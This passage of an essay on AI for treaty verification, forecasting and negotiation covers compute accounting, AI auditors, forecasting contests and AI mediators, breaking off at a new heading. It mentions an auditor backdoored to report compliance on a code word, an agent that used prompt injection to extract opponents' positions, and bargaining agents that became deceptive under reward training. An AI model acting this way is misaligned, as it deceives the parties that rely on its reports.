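| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and intercepted signals | Capable agencies, but perhaps no consent |

The first three layers need new or modified hardware. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them until much more research is done. The other three need little new technology and could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. AI could help by comparing hundreds of interviews for inconsistencies, once the state allowed the interviews.

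Inspectors could combine several of these methods in an approach called compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its owner declares jobs that took 21 million, the inspectors choose some at random, rerun parts of them on a trusted computer, and check that the results match. The remaining 600,000 chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden training run that needed five million. But the owner could claim that a legitimate job took three times as long as it did, and secretly use the difference. The inspectors therefore have to estimate how quickly an efficient operator could have done each job. AI might do this engineering analysis well, but only with trustworthy measurements from the chips or the sensors.

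Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that physical access can often replace missing technology. They compare two ways to locate chips. The first needs no new technology: inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. In the second, each chip proves its own location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes at most five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 km away. A delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can have a different machine reply in the chip's place.

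They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, as Shulman noted, but one training run can be spread across many small data centres, so even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

One of Scher and Thiergart's most promising ideas is for inspectors to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would then not have to interpret the chips' work. A group could still answer users' questions, because text is small, but training a large model across many groups would be slow, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the model. A full update to a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 200 gigabytes, more than 30 million times as much as a 1,000-word answer. Better methods of compressing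 updates or sharing them less often would make the limit on connection speed less effective, so inspectors would have to revise it. Scher and Thiergart think the idea needs only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to confirm that nobody had added a faster cable.

Their other proposals require more new technology. In one, a secure processor beside each AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. This happens inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They said that most of the mechanisms they reviewed would need years of research before use.

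AI that was better than people at engineering could shorten the research needed to design tamper-proof verification hardware. This is probably where superhuman ability would help verification most, though the ability would be in engineering rather than statecraft. Factories would still have to make the devices, and each side would want its own experts to examine any design that the other side's AI might have sabotaged.

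Rules about how a model behaves would be hard to verify even with perfect hardware. A state could show evaluators a harmless model and then deploy another. Secure hardware can confirm that the deployed model is the one evaluators tested, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is too immature to establish many important properties. Baker and colleagues add that a state may comply with a technical rule that fails to prevent the danger it targets. An agreement that limits chips is therefore easier to verify than one that requires safe models, though it may be a poorer guide to whether the models are safe.

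### An inspector that reports only its conclusion

States may also refuse access because an honest inspection would reveal too much. A DNA laboratory's logs could prove that it made no banned sequence, but they would also show a rival what drugs it is developing. For such cases, Forethought proposes an AI auditor that the two sides hire together, after agreeing on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads everything the inspected party holds and asks for records that seem to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both sides, along with whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operators then delete the data.

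The laboratory would have to trust the auditor not to keep a copy of what it inspects or hide information in the wording of its report. Even honest answers can leak a great deal, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item out of a million. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

The other side sees only the verdict and worries that it may be false. Someone might have trained the auditor to report compliance whenever a certain code word appears, or the laboratory might have given it an elaborate set of false records. A government that doubts human inspectors can ask to see their photographs. Here it has agreed not to see that evidence, so it has to trust the auditor's software, the computer it runs on and the data it received.

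Forethought thinks this is technically difficult and that the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, building prototypes that try to detect whether their environment is real or counterfeit, and researching how to prove exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with both parties. Scher and Thiergart also see great value in an AI evaluator that both sides trust, but think it depends on favourable developments in AI.

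A more intelligent auditor would be better at spotting false records but could be harder to trust. Two governments can train a small model together and test it on thousands of agreed cases. They would find it much harder to rule out hidden behaviour in a system cleverer than their own experts. For a narrow question, such as whether a log contains a banned sequence, they might well choose the weaker auditor. Broad questions about a state's intentions would need a more capable auditor, but its answers to those questions would be the hardest to check.

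### Cheats who adapt

The detection rates so far all assume that violators behave as they did in the test cases. A state that wants to cheat will study the detector first, and if it gets a copy, it can test disguises in private. If the detector catches 95% of disguises, and each has an independent chance of success, a state that tries a hundred has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use every time.

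The same problem undermines the common assurance that inspectors will probably catch a forbidden programme because it has many steps and they need to notice only one. The IAEA uses this idea when it maps the routes by which a state could make a bomb, estimates how long each would take, and concentrates its checks on the shortest and most sensitive. If a programme has ten steps, and inspectors have an independent 30% chance of noticing each, they have a 97% chance of noticing at least one. But if all ten steps rely on the same trick to evade the same detector, the chance falls to 30%.

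AI also gives cheats new ways to deceive. The IAEA workshop report warns of fabricated images, video, audio and text, and *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks. Forethought says the technical bar is substantially higher when an institution manipulates the data it hands over, possibly with AI. On this view, a human-level detector is adequate only against human-level concealment. If one side plans its deception with a superhuman system, the other needs a similar system to uncover it, so the case for modest systems fails when a treaty matters most.

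This objection is strong where the evidence is digital and the suspected cheat controls all of it. A good enough AI might generate ten years of laboratory logs with no inconsistencies. The objection is weaker where inspectors have evidence from other sources. A hidden data centre needs chips that someone sold, electricity that someone supplied and staff who might talk, and the cheat has to make its false records agree with all of these. Inspectors can also keep their detectors secret, change them without notice and choose sites at random, so the cheat has to plan for checks it has not seen.

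Greater intelligence doesn't free a cheat from physical constraints either. A cheat can't stop a meter from recording a power station's output without access to the meter. A more intelligent cheat may get that access, for example by breaking into the meter's software, and Scher and Thiergart count highly capable AI systems among the core difficulties of verification. Simple devices with seals that inspectors check by hand would be harder to attack than complicated ones running networked software.

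Where inspectors have to match a cheat's ability, they only need to match it in the relevant skill. A system that detects forged customs records has to know what real records look like about as well as the forger does, but it doesn't need unrelated abilities, such as planning a decade of foreign policy. Such a detector is still somewhat dangerous because a forger who obtained it could use it to improve the forgeries, so governments would have reason to guard it closely.

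A treaty's wording can also make inspection easier. Under a rule against training dangerous models, inspectors have to work out what a hidden group of chips was computing, perhaps against a very capable opponent. If the treaty instead requires every large group of chips to be at a registered site, any large group elsewhere is a breach whatever it was computing, and an inspector of ordinary ability can confirm the breach by counting the chips.

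## Forecasting contests as a test of judgment

An inspector can count the chips at a site today, but a minister who signs a treaty also has to predict whether other governments will still be complying in ten years. Prediction is the strategic judgment skill that researchers can measure best. They can ask forecasters hundreds of precise questions, wait for the outcomes, and score everyone on the same events with a rule such as the Brier score. Nobody can score a country's grand strategy this way, because each country follows only one and nobody finds out how the alternatives would have gone.

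Forecasting scores are useful mainly for comparing forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a forecaster who gets 85% of questions right may be excellent or terrible, depending on how hard the questions were. Contests therefore match forecasters against each other.

Forecasting contests also leave out much of a minister's job. The organisers write the questions, so forecasters don't have to think of a treaty clause that doesn't exist yet. Nor do they have to decide how much pandemic risk is worth accepting for cheaper medicines. They only observe events, whereas a minister has to act, and her actions change what she was trying to predict.

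### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison of AI and human forecasters, called FutureEval. The questions are about future events in science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI (Metaculus, 2026), so no model can have seen the answers in training. Developers enter bots that use language models to research each question and give a probability. Professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks by hand and calls Pros, answer some of the same questions.

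The spring 2026 contest ran from 7 January to 15 April. According to Metaculus, 173 bots, 62 of them its own, forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of these. The main comparison is between a team of the ten best bots and the team of Pros.

The score is logarithmic. Suppose the bot team gave probability *b* to the outcome that happened, and the Pros gave it *p*. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is:

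100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros. If the bots give a treaty a 70% chance of ratification and the Pros give it 60%, the bots score about +15 if it passes and −29 if it fails. One question can therefore move the score much further than the average gap between two good teams.

The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros correctly gave 60%.

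| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 59.8% |

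In mid-2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend, and the bots had just had their worst result. By the following spring they had almost caught up. The two confidence intervals are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it's unclear whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. If the two teams were exactly equal, a gap at least that large would appear in about 94 contests out of 100. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way (the source of the last interval in the table), so the Pros could still be somewhat better or worse than the bots. The change since spring is also too small to show that the bots are still gaining.

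People do better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A ministry that could hire one of those four might still do better with that person than with a bot, although some of the four were probably lucky.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and what Brent crude oil would cost.

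The Cup gives the most points to forecasters who stay closest to the right answer for longest. This rewards constant attention as well as judgment. A bot can forecast on each question soon after it opens and revise every answer overnight, which is hard for a person with a job. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best, and the rankings were still changing near the end. On 20 August, AIs were first, fourth and fifth on the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

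The evidence on superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, while AI systems have kept answering new ones, so the institute estimates how hard each set of questions was and adjusts the scores. For example, if forecasters who answered both sets did worse on the second, it treats the second as harder and gives credit for the difficulty. The confidence intervals overlap, so either side could have a small lead.

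Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from sports or climate databases, while the company's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The company also suspects that some systems copy market prices. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, and the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A bot that repeats a market price will score about as well as the market, but this method can't help a ministry with a question about an unpublished draft treaty, because there is no market price for it.

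| | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | Team of ten chosen professionals | Anyone who enters | Superforecasters who last answered in 2024 |
| AI side | Team of the ten best bots | Individual bots | Individual systems |
| What scores well | Accuracy on the same questions | Accuracy kept up for months | Accuracy after adjusting for difficulty |
| Result in summer 2026 | Close to a tie | AIs first, second and fifth | Probable parity |

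These results are compatible, since a bot can win an open contest that rewards persistence and still be no better than a team of professionals. FutureEval deserves the most weight on skill because its bots and humans forecast the same events in the same season, and the humans are strong forecasters.

### Where the bots' skill comes from

Most of these bots use general-purpose models inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, search and a fixed working procedure. A typical scaffold has the model split a question into parts, send copies of itself to research each part, look up how often similar events have happened, and combine the findings into a probability. Some developers have models from different companies debate the answer. The British startup Mantic adds paywalled specialist data, while Preseen is trying to score pundits on their past predictions to decide whose opinions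 its system should use.

A good scaffold gives a valuable but short-lived lead. Metaculus' *FutureEval* equates that lead to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a follow-up on Alexander's blog, similarly puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. Building a scaffold doesn't take a large organisation. The Cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

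Developers improve their scaffolds by back-testing, which means testing a bot on past events. They give it only the documents available on, say, 1 March, ask what will happen by June, and compare its answer with what happened. Then they change the instructions and run the same questions again. A human forecaster can't do this because she can't forget how past events turned out.

Back-testing can also mislead. A model may have learned the outcome in training, or an old web page may contain a later correction. Picking the best of many versions can also inflate the score. If a developer tests 100 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each one's average score by two points, independently of the others, the best will look about five points better than it really is. Live contests avoid this problem because nobody has the answers yet.

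De Neufville thinks the bots' main advantage is breadth and speed. He used to believe that forecasting depended heavily on hard-to-quantify judgment that people acquire by living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgment as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. A bot doesn't need that substitute, because in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Metaculus has also found that bots that draw on more distinct sources tend to score better.

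If he is right, enough work of the kind any competent researcher could do adds up to something that looks like good judgment. This strongly supports the case for scale, but scale can't be the whole explanation. Language models could already read far faster than people in mid-2025, when the best bots lost to the Pros by 20 points. The models must also have become better at deciding what to read and what to conclude from it. De Neufville himself says forecasting agents can now reason through a question like a skilled human, which he did not believe a year earlier.

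Adding more bots didn't help either. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the ten best, and Wilson reports that every team of 30 or more did worse than those ten. The weaker bots probably share faults that averaging can't remove, such as an old model or a poor search method. So a ministry should pay for deeper research by a few good bots before it buys hundreds of mediocre ones. It also has to pick the good ones from past results, without knowing which will do well next.

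### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting still stands. The best evidence is a near tie between AI and a team of trained humans. The Cup counts slightly against the prediction, but many of its entrants were not trained forecasters.

However, they made the prediction because they thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If they are right, the bots' score should now settle near zero even as the models improve; otherwise, it should become clearly positive. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027. Two close contests in a row are consistent with either possibility. One more may not settle the question, because a six-point margin of error could hide a five-point lead. Four contests of the same size would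 halve the margin to about three points.

Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the contests probably compare bots with people who have some help from AI. If those people could also see the bots' forecasts, they could copy any bot that was clearly better and would never fall far behind. The prediction might then remain true only because the humans were copying the bots. A fair test needs a group of trained people with simple tools and no access to modern AI, and such people are becoming hard to find.

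One spectacular betting record is limited evidence that AI has passed people, because it may owe a lot to luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is almost 16 doublings. A gambler with no skill who staked everything on 16 fair coin tosses would have about one chance in 65,000 of doing as well, but among a million such gamblers, about 15 would. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use these markets. Another company, FutureSearch, has made a steadier but much smaller gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

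Even a profit due to skill would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. FutureSearch bets where its AI disagrees with the market, so it can choose questions on which the other bettors know little. It may also profit by reacting to news a few minutes sooner. A foreign ministry can't limit itself to questions its rivals have misjudged, and a few minutes rarely matter in treaty talks.

### Eight dollars a forecast

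Alexander argues that AI forecasters would add a great deal even if they were no better than the best humans, because they are so cheap. FutureSearch let him try its system on a project by Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

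A person could check its reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of work on vaccines have failed, and the project's own plan leaves little time for trials and mass use before 2040. Alexander then put the question to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10% depending on how she read the wording. The agreement is reassuring, but all the forecasts could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know before 2040.

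A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. At that price, a foreign ministry with 2,000 assumptions behind its policy would pay about $20 million to have each one forecast once. At $8 each, the forecasts would cost $16,000, and repeating them monthly would cost $192,000 a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets cover only a small number of questions of general interest, so they are no substitute.

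The ministry currently has no forecast for most of those assumptions, only the hunch of whoever wrote the paper. Replacing 2,000 hunches with forecasts of professional quality probably does more good than making a few existing forecasts slightly better than any human's. The advantage again comes from scale, even though people usually regard forecasting as a matter of judgment. Governments have started to buy such help, and Mantic has worked for the British government, but this is only evidence of interest so far, not of better decisions.

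Even when forecasts are easy to produce, an official still has to turn a vague worry ("will the neighbours cheat?") into a question with a date and a definite answer. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says advanced models can now write their own questions, which would remove part of this work. But a system that chooses the questions also influences what the ministry pays attention to, and no forecasting contest measures whether it chooses well.

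### From a probability to a decision

De Neufville thinks the harder problem is knowing what to do with an accurate forecast. A minister who knows there is a 30% chance that a rival will sign still knows very little about how to raise that chance. She needs to know why it is low, what would change it, and what it would be under the other drafts she could offer.

That calls for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell them. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement, but they still thought AI was worse at this than top superforecasters and were preparing a new test. So AI's parity on ordinary questions doesn't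 yet extend to conditional ones, which are the kind a minister would most often ask.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead the person using it. Suppose half of all rival governments are friendly and half are hostile. The ministry signs treaties with 80% of the friendly ones and 20% of the hostile ones. The risk of an attack is 1% from a friendly government and 5% from a hostile one, and a treaty does not change either risk. Among governments that signed, the risk is 1.8%, and among those that did not, it is 4.2%. The forecaster would correctly report that the risk is less than half as high where there is a treaty, and the minister might wrongly conclude that signing reduces it.

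She needs instead a causal forecast of what the treaty would change if everything else stayed the same. One way to get this is to ask for a separate forecast under each combination of the other relevant facts. In the example, separating friendly from hostile governments would show that the treaty has no effect. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations. No team of people would work through them all, but a bot could do so for about $8,200 at the price Alexander paid. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says at least one company tries something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out an important fact, and working out what belongs on it may take the kind of insight that extra labour does not provide.

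The institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play it forward many times to see what that decision caused, which they cannot do with history. A game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than diplomacy, so good results would be only a first sign of skill in the real world.

### Forecasts years ahead

Contests provide very little evidence about forecasting over the ten or twenty years that matter for a treaty. The Cup covers four months, and the questions in the spring FutureEval contest all had answers by May. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That difference is impressive, but even the longer period is less than a year.

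Human crowds have been tested over somewhat longer periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and market contracts, with horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good average over a million questions is therefore weak evidence about the few that a government cares about most. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but that study tested people, not AI.

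*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions because they built their reputations on questions that resolved quickly, where they could learn from each result. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes human judgment still has an edge over AI on questions that take years to resolve, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

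A contest that began today with questions about 2036 would produce results only after the bots it tested had been out of use for years. Back-testing would be faster in principle. Researchers could remove all knowledge of recent decades from a model and ask it to forecast what happened in them. But they would have to be sure that no later information had leaked in, and a model trained only on text from before 1990, say, would have much less to learn from than today's models.

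Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The post lists among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts see no flaw in the method, because all such forecasts depend on the same underlying trend, so a hundred wrong ones may amount to a single mistake. Others suspect that the usual technique of starting from past frequencies works badly when a technology is changing so fast. Telling a bot to assume that AI will progress quickly doesn't fix this, because the bot then gives higher numbers for everything about AI without working out what would follow from that progress.

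This affects any forecast of an agreement on AI. Alexander rejected a bot's low odds of an AI treaty between the United States and China. He may be right, since the chance of a treaty depends partly on how alarming AI becomes, which forecasters have predicted poorly. But a minister who overrules the bot whenever she dislikes its answer gains nothing from its skill. She would do better to decide beforehand which kinds of question she will trust it on, based on its record on each, and to treat AI policy as one where that record is poor. Even then, low odds would not be a reason to give up on the treaty, because if every government read a 5% forecast as advice not to negotiate, the forecast would help cause the failure it predicted.

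## Negotiation, mediation and persuasion: experiments and theoretical limits

A ministry that negotiates despite poor odds must find terms the other governments will accept, which looks like a search problem. Even a much simpler draft than the one with twenty open clauses, with ten issues and five options for each, allows 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) packages, too many for a delegation to examine.

The search is worthwhile because governments care about different things. Suppose one government values getting its way on inspections at 8 points and on the transition period at 2, while another values them at 2 and 8. Each gets 5 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Negotiators call this kind of trade log-rolling.

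Computers are good at finding such trades. If the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts, the software needs only 50 scores from each side and can settle the issues one at a time. The search is harder when issues interact, for example if a state will accept surprise inspections only with a strong clause on trade secrets, but a computer can still check all ten million packages quickly. Getting honest scores is harder, because a government that admits it cares little about the transition period can't demand much in return for giving way on it.

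### AI delegates and a neutral mediator

In its 2026 sketches of coordination tools, Forethought proposes AI delegates that would learn these scores in private. Each delegate reads its government's documents, asks officials about important points that remain unclear, and builds a model of what the government wants. The delegates then talk to a neutral AI mediator, which can hear secrets from every side without passing them on. The mediator looks for deals that all sides would like. Each delegate takes the proposed deal back to its government and explains what the government would have to give up to get more.

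Much of this is ordinary staff work, done in large volume. The difficult parts are security and loyalty. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably serve its government's real interests instead of flattering it. It suggests practising on small disputes, such as office temperature. It also warns that companies could use confidential bargaining tools to fix prices.

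Forethought notes that, because of certain impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator. Better engineering may not remove this incentive.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known of these theorems in 1983. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not to the other. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, summarise the theorem as showing that no trading rule can meet all four of these conditions.

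- **Efficiency:** the trade happens whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- **Incentive compatibility:** each side does best on average by reporting its value honestly, provided the other does too.
- **Individual rationality:** neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- **Budget balance:** whatever the buyer pays goes to the seller, and no outsider adds or removes money.

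The theorem also assumes that the two values are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.

A small example shows why the conditions conflict. Government A wants to inspect a site in country B and will pay for access. The inspection is worth either $20 million or $100 million to A, and costs B either nothing or $80 million in lost secrets. All four combinations are equally likely, and each government knows only its own figure. The table shows the two governments' combined gain from a deal.

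| | B's cost is $0 | B's cost is $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| **A's value is $20 million** | $20 million | No worthwhile deal |
| **A's value is $100 million** | $100 million | $20 million |

A rule that always made the worthwhile deals would create $35 million on average. But when the inspection is worth $100 million to A, A could claim it was worth only $20 million. A would still get a deal whenever B's cost was zero, which is half the time, and would pay at most $20 million per deal on average. Lying would therefore earn A at least $40 million on average, so the rule must give A at least that much for telling the truth. Likewise, when B's cost is zero, B could claim it was $80 million, so the rule must give B at least $40 million too. Each government is in this position half the time, so the rule must give each at least $20 million on average, or $40 million in total. That is at least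 $5 million more than the deals create, so the rule cannot work unless an outsider pays the difference.

The loss need not be large. If the rule refuses each of the two $20 million deals one time in six, lying becomes less attractive, and the average bill falls to $33.3 million. The deals then create exactly that much, which is 95% of the original $35 million. The loss is larger in other examples, but Liu and colleagues prove that the best workable rule always captures at least half of the possible gains. No higher guarantee is possible, because they also found a case where the rule captures no more than half. So the theorem means that some good deals will fail, but it doesn't put most of the value of negotiating out of reach.

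### What a cleverer mediator could change

The theorem's limit comes from incentives, so more computing power does not remove it. A mediator of unlimited intelligence that knew only what the two governments told it would still face a $40 million bill with $35 million to pay it. Once a competent mediator has found the best workable rule, a superhuman one can't improve on it without changing the situation.

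Redesigning the deal is one way to change it. Suppose someone invents an inspection method that protects B's secrets so well that it never costs more than $10 million. Every deal is now worthwhile, and the governments can fix the price at $15 million. Neither can gain by lying, because the price no longer depends on what they say. Superhuman insight may be most valuable in a negotiation when it produces inventions like this, and experts could check the new method before anyone relied on it.

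Another way is to make the private information less private. A mediator could estimate B's cost from its budgets and trade statistics, or B could open its files to an AI that reports only its conclusion, like the AI inspectors that Forethought proposes for treaties. The checks wouldn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the mediator catches one lie in eight, cancels the deal when it does, and never accuses an honest government. The average gain from lying then falls from $40 million to $35 million, which lowers the total bill to the $35 million that the deals create. In this example, that is enough to make every worthwhile deal possible.

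Disclosure helps only if a side's files show its real position. A minister's lowest acceptable price may exist only in her head, and a government that expects the mediator to check its files may plant a false memo. Both sides also have to trust the mediator with their files, which raises the security problem again.

Experiments with AI bargainers give some reason to expect lies. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised, as the theorem would predict, although poor bargaining could have the same effect. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents trained with rewards for bargaining gains became deceptive under several versions of the training. A more skilful delegate could therefore make honest disclosure harder.

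### The Habermas Machine

Mediation is easier to test when people only have to agree on a statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many statements of the group's shared views, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

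To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The machine wrote somewhat longer statements, but group members still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do against an experienced diplomat.

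Other groups used only the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after mediation but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in groups that had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so private mediation itself may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

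The machine's statements were slightly better than the human ones, largely because it could draft so many. A human mediator submitted one statement after several minutes' work, while the machine could draft dozens and predict everyone's vote on each within seconds. According to the follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, this simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The machine didn't need great general ability. It used Chinchilla, an older and fairly small language model specially trained for this task, and Tessler and colleagues found evidence that it did better than the larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro working from instructions alone. They say the main opportunity is fast, fair mediation for many people, not "superhuman" mediation.

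They tested groups of no more than five, though. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round (*Habermolt*, 2026). *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) also describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) add that endorsement alone is a poor measure of success, because participants also need to be able to trace and contest what the system did with their views.

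The biggest difference from a foreign ministry's negotiations is that these participants gave up nothing by agreeing. When 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the machine, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. Diplomats with fixed instructions on an issue that matters to their governments may behave more like the people discussing Brexit.

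### Bargaining between AI agents

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Walmart began with contract renegotiations that its staff could not have handled one by one. The benefit was scale, because these contracts would often not have been renegotiated otherwise.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find out what makes AI negotiators effective. According to the first version of the paper, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for the agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and bargained with every other agent over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. This produced about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan gives a later total of more than 180,000.

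Warm agents, whose instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached more deals. This earned them more overall in the tenancy and job exercises, where the two sides could trade concessions. When they reached a deal, however, they got a smaller share of it, and dominant agents got a larger one.

The best all-round agent was instructed to prepare before it spoke. It ranked its goals, set a walk-away price, considered what the other side might want, and compared several strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and was in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals and the 93rd for how much of that value it kept.

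Since every agent used the same model, this one won through better moves, not greater speed. But its moves were standard advice from negotiation textbooks. People often lack the time to follow that advice fully, whereas an AI agent can prepare as thoroughly for its thousandth negotiation as for its first. The competition ranked AI agents against one another, so it doesn't show that any of them could beat a good human negotiator.

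The agent that kept the most value for itself used prompt injection, a trick that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their positions, then pressed them for better terms. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. A foreign ministry would have to worry about prompt injection before telling an AI delegate the worst terms it would accept.

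Differences in ability also matter when two agents bargain with each other. In the retail price negotiations in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. On a $500 million settlement, that would be $10 million. Having the stronger agent matters less in the DNA talks, where the ministry needs lasting compliance.

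An agent can also agree too readily. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent bought a phone for $900 when its user wanted to spend $500. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research in which AI agents were more inclined to agree than people, which made bargaining more efficient but possibly less equal. A ministry would need to test whether its agent could reject a bad treaty.

### AI against expert persuaders

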